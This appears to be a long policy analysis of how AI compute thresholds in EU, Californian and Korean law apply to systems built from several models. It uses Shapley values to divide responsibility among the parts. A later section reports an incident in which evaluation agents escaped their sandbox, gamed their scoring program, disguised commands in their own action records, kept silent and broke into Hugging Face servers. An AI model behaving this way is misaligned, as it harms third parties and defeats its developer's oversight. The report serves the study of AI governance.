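The last method adds inference compute because, as Ansari notes, running a larger ensemble can substitute for training a larger model. Suppose the count starts from the largest component, and each of the three models has 70 billion parameters and writes 1,000 tokens per question. The committee then uses about 4.2 × 10^14 operations per question, and the count reaches the threshold after 14 billion questions. A homework helper that answered 100 million questions a day would reach it in about five months, while a criminal group using the same committee with a thousandth of the traffic would take nearly four centuries.

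Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a better way to count inference, by converting it into the training compute it can replace. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. The committee uses only three times as much inference as one of its members. If the same rate held for such a small increase, which is a big assumption, the committee would match a model trained with between 8.3 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 operations, a range that includes the threshold. For mathematics and coding, Pistillo and Villalobos give a less favourable rate, which would put the committee at roughly 8 × 10^24, below the threshold. The figure would also change whenever a user asked for more attempts per question.

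The table compares the five methods, with a fourth case of fourteen unrelated models the size of Llama 3 8B:

| | Three unrelated models | Three copies of one model | Three fine-tuned versions of one model | Fourteen small models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest component | 4.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 4.04 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Sum of all components | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.21 × 10^25 | 1.01 × 10^25 |
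| Sum of distinct models | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.21 × 10^25 | 1.01 × 10^25 |
| Each training run once | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 4.12 × 10^24 | 1.01 × 10^25 |
| Largest component plus inference | 4.0 × 10^24, rising with use | 4.0 × 10^24, rising with use | 4.04 × 10^24, rising with use | 7.2 × 10^23, rising with use |

An integrator would often struggle to use any of these, because developers seldom publish their training compute. Even a developer's own figure is approximate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it applies the AI Act, allow estimates to be off by up to 30%. With that margin, if the estimate is 1.2 × 10^25, the true total could be anywhere from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25.

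### Components that change with each request

The committee so far has had three fixed members, but routers and planners like Sakana AI's Fugu products choose their components for each request. Suppose the integrator's software can call ten models, each trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and uses between one and five of them depending on the question. If the law adds up the training compute of the models used, a request that needs two comes to 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a request that needs three comes to 1.2 × 10^25, so the law would cover the system for some questions but not others.

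Adding up all ten gives 4 × 10^25 for every request, even if the software sends nearly all requests to one model. The integrator could then cross the threshold by adding models that nobody uses. A regulator could register the list of available models, but the list may change every few weeks, and customers may change it too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nine explicitly let users choose between models from different providers.

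EU law has a related problem with any system that changes after release, because a "substantial modification" can require a new assessment. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They advise companies to begin with an inventory of the agent's actions in the outside world, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Unlike a compute total, such an inventory could stay accurate when the integrator swaps one model for another, but it gives no single number to compare with a threshold.

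### Models and systems in EU law

The uncertainty about composed systems has existed for as long as the thresholds have. While SB 1047 was still before the California Legislature, Harned noted in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that a Mixture-of-Agents had outscored GPT-4 Omni, although each of its six models was below 10^26 FLOP. He found it unclear how the thresholds would apply to such a system.

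The EU's AI Act has become somewhat clearer about which number applies to a composed system, because it regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and others can build it into many products. An AI system is the working product, which infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect its surroundings. The 10^25 threshold applies only to models.

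The European Commission advises in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the typical agent contains at least one general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, because it usually has an interface. The rules for models and the rules for systems then both apply, often to different companies. Nannini and colleagues explain that the model's developer has the duties for models, and whoever provides the agent has the duties for systems. A company that builds its own model into its own product has both sets of duties.

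The duties for a system depend on what people use it for, not on training compute. If the three-model committee helps a company's lawyers search contracts, the integrator has few duties. If it ranks job applicants, it is a high-risk system, and the integrator will need risk management, logging and human oversight. According to the Commission's page, the high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the category.

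So the three developers in the example have only the basic duties for models above 10^23 FLOP, and the integrator has whatever duties follow from how the committee is used. Nobody has to evaluate the committee for systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, so a capability that appears only when models work together is hard to fit into the definition.

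The committee is more naturally read as a system containing three models than as a model itself, because the European Commission's guidelines date the start of a model's life from its large pretraining run, and the committee never had one. Someone could still argue that it is a model, since the integrator could sell it as Sakana AI sells Fugu, and customers could build it into their products as they would a single model. In that case its compute would presumably be 1.2 × 10^25, because the Commission generally counts all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities.

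The Commission has not settled the matter. It calls its views on agents "only preliminary", and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists Commission guidelines up to July 2026, none of them specifically about agents. In April 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Act covers agents "mainly" as having elements of general-purpose AI systems, according to Bertuzzi (2026).

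Caputo thinks the Act's focus on models was reasonable when legislators drafted it but is becoming a liability as systems and agents grow more important as sources of risk. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want to move oversight to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. In the three-model example, that would shift attention from the developers to the integrator.

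### Modifying, merging and joining

An integrator can also become the provider of a model by modifying it. The AI Act doesn't specify how large the modification must be. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as an indicator of such a change, and the integrator becomes the provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For one of the committee's models, a third is about 1.33 × 10^24 operations.

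If the integrator doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. For the three-model committee, this rule would lower the limit by a factor of 40.

The Commission expects few modifications to meet this test at present, and its *General FAQ* calls such cases exceptional. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

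Joining unmodified models takes no training compute, so it doesn't meet the one-third test. The committee may be more capable than its members, but the members haven't changed. The guidelines also mention modifying a model "with or without integrating it into an AI system", which suggests that integration alone is not a modification.

An integrator could even do a lot of training without becoming a provider. If it fine-tuned each of the three models with 1.3 × 10^24 operations, it would stay just under the one-third threshold for each, but would use 3.9 × 10^24 operations in total, almost enough to train a fourth such model.

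If the integrator instead merges the models' weights into a single new model, the European Commission counts the compute used to train all the weights that went into it. Three unrelated models of 4 × 10^24 would produce a model of 1.2 × 10^25, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risk. Averaging weights usually works only for versions of one original model, and the guidelines don't specify whether the original model's training run then counts once or three times. It is also unclear who would have the resulting duties, because merging takes very little compute and so might not make the integrator a provider.

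When one model is distilled from another, the guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher model. They count the compute used to generate training text with the teacher, including samples the developer discards, unless the text is public. A router like Fugu is a language model, so it has its own training total. By the same logic, that total should include the compute used to run the other models while collecting Fugu's training examples, but not the compute used to train those models.

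The law thus treats similar products very differently. A customer might not notice whether an answer came from three models voting or from one merged model, but only the merged model has a training compute total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes use of its model in the EU, and an integrator then sells a system containing that model there, the Commission treats the integrator as the model's provider, even if the integrator hasn't changed the model. An integrator that combined three such models would have the basic duties for each, but still none for systemic risk.

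The Commission could also designate one of the components as posing systemic risk despite its low compute. Its advice on agents mentions autonomy and tool use as factors that can be decisive. Designation would put the heavier duties on the component's developer, who may know nothing about the committee.

### California and South Korea

The thresholds in California and South Korea are ten times as high, so the equivalent committee has three models of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, which add up to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

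The compute total in California's SB 53 covers the successive stages of training one model, including later fine-tuning and other material modifications, but does not combine the totals of several models. Joining models together might count as a material modification, but it takes almost no compute and would hardly change the total. In any case, the law's duties fall on whoever trains the model, which the integrator has not done.

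The answer is less certain if one company trained all three models, because SB 53 doesn't separate models from systems as clearly as EU law does. It defines an artificial intelligence model as "an engineered or machine-based system", which is close to the EU's definition of a system. The company's committee might therefore count as a single model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It probably doesn't, because a foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, and the company trained only the components.

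Read literally, SB 53 can also leave a frontier model with no frontier developer when two companies work on it in turn. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 appears to make the result a frontier model. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold, and neither company has.

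Under SB 53, combinations matter once a single component is above 10^26 operations. Making a frontier model available for others to combine with other software counts as deploying it, so its developer must publish a transparency report. The developer's assessment of catastrophic risk can leave out harm from a combination only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions, so they probably treat the three-model committee the same way.

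California's vetoed SB 1047 dealt with combinations more directly. Its definition of a "covered model derivative" included a copy of a covered model combined with other software, even if the copy itself was unchanged. The covered model's developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm, and to make sure, as far as possible, that people could trace a derivative's actions back to that derivative. The developer would not have been responsible for harm from a combination with "other software, including other models" if its model had not materially contributed to the harm.

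Under SB 1047, the integrator would still have had no duties as a developer unless it had done enough training itself. The rule on combinations applied only if one of the models was already covered, so a system combining three models trained with 4 × 10^25 operations each would not have been covered. Pistillo and Villalobos similarly point out that the bill would not have applied to training that reused a smaller model if that model was below the threshold.

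South Korea's rule may come closest to covering the committee as a whole. Cooley describes it as applying to AI systems, rather than models, with cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, and it places the duties on those systems' operators. A system's cumulative compute could mean the sum over its components, in which case the rule would cover the committee if it also met the law's other criteria. But this reading is uncertain because it relies on the wording of an English summary of a Korean decree, and ZwillGen uses "model" and "system" interchangeably when describing the same rule.

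### The models behind deployed agents

A practical argument for counting by model is that, if most systems rely on a few large models, regulators can reach most systems through the developers of those models, without finding every integrator. In the EU, a provider of a model with systemic risk must already consider the model's use in agents when managing that risk.

Surveys support the factual part of this argument. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they surveyed relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The main exceptions were agents from Chinese companies that used their own models. They think this concentration could cause outages and safety failures across many products at once, but they also expect it to make evaluation easier, since evaluators can focus on a handful of models.

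*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combined a survey of deployed agents with 20 detailed case studies. Seventeen of the 20 used closed models, and 14 used models without further training. The European one-third test and California's rule on later fine-tuning would make no difference for those 14.

Of the 22 deployed agents for which the survey recorded the number of models, 59% used more than one. The case studies suggest that the reasons were mostly practical. Some teams sent easy subtasks to a cheap model and hard ones to a powerful model. Others paired a language model with one for speech or chemistry, or kept an old model running because a newer one would have broken their software. None of these systems pools its models' answers to do better than its best model would alone. When one large model does the difficult work and small ones help, the largest model's training compute is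 a reasonable summary, and adding the compute of the others would make little difference.

Still, duties on large models may not reach most systems, because a popular model can fall below the legal threshold. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so an agent using Claude may contain no frontier model as California defines the term. The argument that these duties reach most systems is much stronger for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

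The surveys also cover only part of the market. Staufer and colleagues selected publicly available, general-purpose products that had many users or came from prominent companies, and left out tools that companies use only internally. The mix is different in research. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026), a review of published studies, counted 83 uses of language models, of which 26 involved open models. People often choose open models to control how the system runs. That control would also appeal to someone planning a cyberattack, who wouldn't want a model's developer to see the requests. So committees of smaller open models, which a threshold is most likely to miss, may also be the ones that worry regulators most.

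Finally, a duty to test a component doesn't extend to the system built from it. Only four of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined had a safety document about the agent itself, and for 23 they found no information about outside testing. They give the example of HubSpot, a business software company whose customers assemble their own agents on its platform using OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't anticipate everything its customers will do with the agents, and the customers can't inspect the underlying model. OpenAI, which is further removed from those customers, can test its model with common tools and in typical agents, but not in a combination that a customer has yet to build.

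## Which part of a composed system is dangerous?

When an untested combination of models does damage, someone has to work out what went wrong. Suppose a bank's software pays an invoice only if at least two of three models, each from a different developer, approve it. Someone submits a forged invoice, all three models approve it, and the bank loses $900,000.

An investigator might want to know which model caused the loss, which part of the system a regulator should restrict, and who is answerable. These questions can have different answers. The cause might be a weakness all three models share, such as trusting any invoice with a familiar letterhead. The best restriction might be a limit on how much the payment software can send without a person's approval. The bank might be answerable, because it chose the models and decided to rely on them.

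A regulator who relies on a compute threshold treats all this as one question, assuming that the danger comes from whichever model had the large training run and that its developer can do something about it. Those assumptions are reasonable when one large model does everything, but they fit the bank's committee badly.

### When no part is necessary

Lawyers usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without a given act or thing. The three models in the bank's committee together approved a forged invoice, but under this test none of them caused the harm, because the other two would still have approved the payment without it. Nor was any one model's approval enough to release the money.

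Courts have faced this problem in cases where two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. They generally don't excuse both people who started the fires, and many ask whether each fire was a substantial factor in the loss. SB 53 similarly lets a developer's risk assessment omit harm from a combination if the developer's model did not materially contribute to it. All three models in the committee presumably contributed materially, but the law doesn't specify how much contribution is material.

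A regulator deciding what to restrict needs to know which parts, if removed or repaired, would prevent the harm. In the committee of three models, these are any two of the models. If the regulator made one developer train its model to recognise forged invoices, the other two would still outvote it, so a rule that applied only to the largest model would not have prevented the harm.

Other designs do have a critical part. Suppose a lead model plans a cyberattack and either of two worker models can carry it out. Removing the lead stops the attack, and so does removing both workers. If only one worker is removed, the other carries out the attack.

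### The Shapley value

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result among its contributors in 1953. Imagine adding the parts of a system one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the part whose arrival first makes the result possible gets all the credit. A part's Shapley value is the fraction of the orders in which it gets the credit. More generally,

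φ(i) = average over all orders of ( v(P + i) − v(P) )

Here P is the set of parts that arrive before part i, and v is what a set of parts can achieve. In these examples v is 1 if the set can produce the harm and 0 if it can't.

In the bank's committee, the second model to arrive always completes the majority. Three models can arrive in six orders, and each model comes second in two of them, so each has a Shapley value of one third. The system with a lead and two workers gives a less even result:

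| Order of arrival | Part that makes the attack possible |
|---|---|
| Lead, worker A, worker B | Worker A |
| Lead, worker B, worker A | Worker B |
| Worker A, lead, worker B | Lead |
| Worker B, lead, worker A | Lead |
| Worker A, worker B, lead | Lead |
| Worker B, worker A, lead | Lead |

The lead gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its value is two thirds. Each worker gets the credit in one order, so its value is one sixth.

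Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole, parts that contribute equally get equal shares, a part that never contributes gets nothing, and the shares for two separate results can be added. These are attractive conditions for dividing a bill. If a court had already decided that all three developers must compensate the bank, it could reasonably charge each $300,000. If the same loss had come from the lead and its two workers, the lead's developer would pay $600,000 and the other two $150,000 each.

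But a part's Shapley value is not evidence of fault. A worker model that ran an ordinary database search on the lead's instructions could have the same value as one that wrote code it had identified as malicious. The calculation also uses what each set of parts could have done, not what they actually did. If the third model in the bank's committee had rejected the invoice and been outvoted, its Shapley value for this kind of loss would still be one third.

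A regulator also can't decide what to restrict from the shares alone. The two workers have a combined value of only one third, but restricting both is as effective as restricting the lead. If anyone can download the workers, restricting the lead is probably the only practical choice. If anyone can download the lead, and the workers need a tool that one company controls, restricting the tool makes more sense.

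The shares also change with facts that seem irrelevant to blame. With n interchangeable workers, the lead gets the credit in every ordering except those where it is added first, so its share is n/(n + 1). Going from two workers to ten raises that share from two thirds to ten elevenths and leaves each worker with less than 1%. An integrator could therefore shrink a worker developer's share by adding spare workers that the system never uses.

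The split of credit also depends on whether the parts are models or companies. Suppose one company supplied two of the bank's three models. Counting by model, that company gets two thirds of the credit and the other developer gets one third. Counting by company, the first gets all the credit, because it can produce the harm alone and the second never adds anything. The same difficulty arises with copies and distinct models when adding up training compute, and the law would again have to choose how to count.

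Finally, calculating the shares requires knowing what every combination of parts could have done. An investigator could test all eight combinations of three parts, counting the empty one. Thirty parts have more than a billion. Researchers can estimate the shares from a random sample of the orders in which parts can be added, but each order requires running the system again with some parts missing. They could do this for a committee that reads invoices, but hardly for an attack on a real company.

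### Safe models in unsafe teams

Models also behave differently when they work together, but the calculation so far treats each part's ability as fixed. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents in teams checking less and more often ignoring a problem or passing it on.

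This can outweigh the advantage of having more reviewers. Suppose a single agent checks for a certain fault 90% of the time, while each agent in a team of five relies partly on the others and checks only 30% of the time. If the agents decide independently, the probability that at least one of them checks is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, so the team misses the fault more often than the single agent. If each agent checked 40% of the time, the team would do slightly better than the single agent, at 92%.

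Srinivasan and colleagues also tested remedies. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Both successful remedies take little effort, and integrators can use them without retraining a model. But they also show a problem for any rule about models, because a few lines of instructions can make a team of the same models more or less safe without changing their training compute, training data or individual test results.

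Sometimes every agent does its own job well and the group still suffers. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, November 2026) simulated four settings with shared resources and found that the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Suppose ten people share a computing cluster with just enough capacity for all of them. If each person's agent reserves twice what its user needs, in case the other agents do the same, the cluster can serve only five people. Testing any one agent with its own user would not reveal this problem, because the agent would be serving that user diligently.

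Deliberate misuse raises the same problem. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in 2024 that people can use combinations of models to do harm even when each model is safe by itself.

Tomašev and colleagues take this reasoning furthest in *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025). They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human competence across most kinds of work, could first appear in a group of less capable agents that have complementary skills and tools and pass work to one another. They call this the patchwork hypothesis. Most safety research assumes instead that general intelligence would first appear as one very capable model. If the patchwork hypothesis is right, a regulator could test every model on the market and find none with general capability, even though a system of agents already had it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want safeguards for the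 transactions between agents, such as audits and records of each agent's reputation, as well as safeguards for the agents themselves.

Nobody has shown that such a patchwork exists. The experiments on agent teams described earlier give some reason for doubt, since teams did much worse than single agents on work that doesn't divide neatly, and general capability would have to include a lot of that work. However, the hypothesis requires only that enough useful work can be passed between agents, and that agents can find each other and cooperate without a person arranging it, even if teams don't beat single agents at everything. In July 2026, a large number of agents found each other and cooperated in this way.

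### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. To measure their full ability, it ran the models without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Tens of thousands of agents worked on the tasks, each supposedly isolated from the others and from the internet. Some escaped this isolation, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and stole four private code repositories.

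METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate on a shared message board, about 700 of which went on to take part in the attack. A later commentary, *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026), puts the number of attackers at 533. The difference may come from what counts as taking part. By either count, several hundred agents were involved. They became a system by exchanging more than 70,000 messages in about five days, without an integrator to assemble them, and nobody could have listed the system's components before the attack.

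One agent in the group became an important coordinator. By METR's estimate, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often delegated parts of them, and of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Still, it was not a lead model like the one in the earlier example, because most assignments came from other agents, which could probably have carried on without it.

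Many agents first looked for a way to cheat because their own task was impossible. Some of the flaws included in ExploitGym turned out to be impossible to exploit in the required way. Agents on the message board then worked together on projects to fool the program that scored them. METR concludes that they reached milestones none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that would give the others information. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. METR thinks the main aim was to learn how the scoring program worked, whereas OpenAI reports that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks.

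According to Leech and Fraser, around 50 agents declined to join the attack, but none told a person what was happening. This resembles, on a much larger scale, the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues measured. But joining a break-in is different from neglecting a check, and Leech and Fraser say most of the attackers recognised that the activity was out of scope and unethical.

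### Dividing responsibility between two models

The agents in the intrusion ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI also sold GPT-5.6 Sol to customers in a version with safeguards. It concludes that the research model primarily drove the attack. Agents using that model found and shared the first credentials for Hugging Face accounts, and one of them was responsible for the main chain of steps that OpenAI could confirm.

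OpenAI attributes a smaller part of the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent using it checked some exposed credentials and created a repository on Hugging Face. Another reproduced a technique already used in the attack and ran code on a different server, but tried and failed to get wider access. Two more read small amounts of private data, one of them with a credential from the message board. All four agents committed intrusions, but they relied partly on earlier discoveries.

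This division calls for a little caution, because OpenAI investigated its own incident and assigned most of the blame to a model it had never sold. It did hire outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not set out to confirm OpenAI's account. Its investigators had six days on the premises and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Still, METR's findings do not contradict the conclusion that the research model did most of the damage.

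Early news reports mentioned three models. The third was probably another unreleased OpenAI model, whose agents gained administrator access inside the company's own network in a separate episode on 19 July. OpenAI doesn't count this episode as part of the Hugging Face intrusion, but these agents used material that the earlier ones had left behind. The two groups contributed to the same breach of OpenAI's systems but may not have run at the same time, in which case a list of components made at any one moment would be incomplete.

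Several causes lay outside the models. The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to cheat, and Hugging Face users had left working credentials where anyone could find them. OpenAI had also missed warnings. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted the company to unusual activity linked to ExploitGym agents, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says the safeguards in its commercial products would have detected the attack as unsafe.

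Despite this complexity, it is fairly easy to decide who is answerable. OpenAI trained the models, designed the experiment, ran it without the usual safeguards and operated the network. No other developer or integrator shared those decisions. It is less clear which laws apply. An expert from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that a foreign state behind the same intrusion would likely have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But that law mostly covers intentional access, and no person at OpenAI intended the intrusion.

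### Did California's law cover it?

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, writes that the state said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. "Threshold" could mean two things here, and people have offered both as the reason the law didn't apply.

The first is the compute threshold, which Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blamed in the December statement described earlier. The argument is that SB 53 defines critical safety incidents in terms of frontier models, so OpenAI doesn't have to report an incident involving only its smaller models, even though training others above 10^26 operations made it a frontier developer. The statement alone doesn't establish that both models were below the threshold, because OpenAI doesn't publish its models' training compute and McCandlish works for a competitor.

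The other reason is that developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. Catastrophic here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to a California Assembly analysis. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control, among the conduct that can create a catastrophic risk. The agents did both, but nobody died and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

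SB 53 may not exclude the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, although KQED reports that it expressly does. Under the law, an incident is also reportable without any injury if a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies to evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour. ExploitGym was designed to test whether models could exploit software, and the test did not call for them to deceive OpenAI.

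The August reports, published after KQED's article, make the point more important. Agents extensively researched how to alter the records of their own actions. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised a command, though always on a small scale. A lawyer could argue that these were deceptive techniques against the developer's monitoring. Another could reply that the agents were trying to fool the scoring program, or that the disguises were too minor to increase any catastrophic risk. The office of California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents were reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would require companies to disclose such incidents.

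The distinction between the two reasons matters for repairing the law, because an incident must pass both tests to be reportable. A wider definition of an incident would not have made this one reportable if the models were below 10^26 operations. If they were above that threshold, only a wider definition could have helped, because lowering it to 10^25 would have changed nothing.

SB 53 requires developers to send the state summaries of risks from internal use, through Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. This duty might have applied to the research model earlier, because it doesn't depend on an incident or a public release, but it too covers only frontier models. The public still would not have seen the summaries, because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law.

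California reviewed its AI safety framework in the autumn, after what the governor's office described as dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities elsewhere. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the review with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which announced the results on 18 November, recommends expanding incident reporting. It also recommends giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to develop its own successors.

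None of these proposals gives a new compute figure. The recommendation most relevant to the 10^26 threshold calls for "baseline standards that all AI companies must follow", along with independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Read literally, this would impose some duties on developers of any size, regardless of how much compute they use. It would be hard to apply to every small company that trains a model, so a legislature would probably still set some threshold. The wording also refers to companies and models, so it is unclear how it would apply to a combination of models that no company had planned.

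Two years earlier, Newsom objected to size-based thresholds in his veto message for SB 1047, writing that a law focused only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The Hugging Face attack fits that warning if the models were below the threshold. But SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The review now recommends something similar, so some provisions can be useful even if the rule for deciding who must follow them is poor.

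### How much did one model do?

Defenders of rules about models can reply that in most composed systems, one strong model does the difficult work. The deployed products described in the previous section mostly fit this pattern. A regulator can expect to remove most of the danger from such a system by restricting the strong model, even though responsibility is hard to divide among the components in theory.

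The Hugging Face attack supports this, even though it involved hundreds of agents. According to OpenAI, one model drove the attack, and a single agent using that model carried out the main chain of steps. The attack would probably have gone much the same way without GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would probably have been smaller without the research model, since the GPT-5.6 Sol agents reused discoveries and got less access. The split of credit under Shapley's method depends on whether each model could have carried out the attack alone, which nobody has tested. If only the research model could have, it gets all the credit. If GPT-5.6 Sol could also have done so, given more time, each gets half.

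Yet a compute threshold would have been a poor way to identify the strong model. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. If their training compute was also similar, the two would have fallen on the same side of almost any threshold, although one played a much larger part in the attack. OpenAI emphasises a difference in what it trained the research model to do, which included persisting with a task and collaborating with other agents. Both are ordinary commercial goals, since a customer who leaves an agent to work overnight wants it to keep trying and to share what it learns.

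The research model may also have learned during training, without OpenAI intending it, that looking for other agents is useful. Agents had used an earlier message board during training runs in May, and the research model's training overlapped with the period when that board was available. If the model did learn this there, part of the danger came from the environment in which OpenAI trained it, and measuring compute or examining the original training data would not have revealed it.

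The single agent's role can also be overstated. The agent behind the principal chain had access to a board full of other agents' findings, and METR judged that the projects that led to the attack involved work no agent could have done alone. Testing one isolated copy might have shown that the research model could break into a server, but it would have revealed much less about what hundreds of copies would do once they could communicate.

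OpenAI restricted both the model and the system around it, without choosing between these explanations. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It also removed the shared service through which the agents had communicated, and reduced the test environment's access to the outside world for every model.

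## What a rule could measure instead

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could restrict both the model and the system around it because it controlled both. A legislature has to decide in advance who has duties and what those duties are, and it can use a different measure for each. For example, it might cover companies based on how much they spend, then require them to test what their systems can do. Policy writers use the term "trigger" for the rule that determines who is covered.

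Most alternatives to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP change what triggers the law. The trigger could be a lower compute figure, the company's size, test results, or how well a model predicts text. A law could also regulate how people run AI systems, regardless of who trained the models.

### A lower compute threshold

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026. The case for it became stronger in December, when Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. A matching American figure would also add little accounting, because companies that sell models in Europe already have to work out whether they are above 10^25.

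David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November to the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), this is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. Sacks argued that the threshold would therefore cover developers of less capable systems, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

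Epoch estimates that GPT-6 Astra was trained with 9.4 × 10^26 operations, so 10^27 is a fair figure for the largest training runs. But some Claude models trained with less than 10^26 operations advanced the frontier of capability, so a leading model's training compute can be less than ten times the proposed threshold. A model may well be weak if it was trained with a hundredth of the largest known compute, but not necessarily if it was trained with a twentieth.

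Sacks's claim about who could cross the threshold is better supported. At the chip prices used earlier for SB 1047, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million to $14 million. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and more companies will be able to as chips get cheaper.

The objection about small firms applies mainly to duties that depend on compute alone, since a second test based on company size can exempt them. A 2025 California Assembly analysis describes amendments that added a $100 million revenue test to the compute test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. SB 53 ended up with a $500 million revenue test for its heavier duties. Anthropic's proposal is also limited to large developers.

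A lower threshold would still go out of date. At the rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, a tenfold reduction would delay that by roughly 10 to 25 months. Training techniques also differ in how much capability they add per unit of compute, a problem that Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* describes and that a lower threshold would not solve.

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would still not cover the three-model committee, because each of its models took 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It would cover the models in a committee of three at 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, which the American laws do not cover now. But their developers would have to assess the models separately, and the integrator would still have no duty to assess the combination.

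### The company instead of the model

Under entity-based regulation, features of the company determine whether the rules apply. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) compare how American law treats drugs and banks, and they think AI development is much more like banking. Regulators can approve medicines product by product because each one goes through a long development process and doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. A safe financial product can become dangerous overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank, so many of the rules depend on the bank's size and apply to its activities as a whole.

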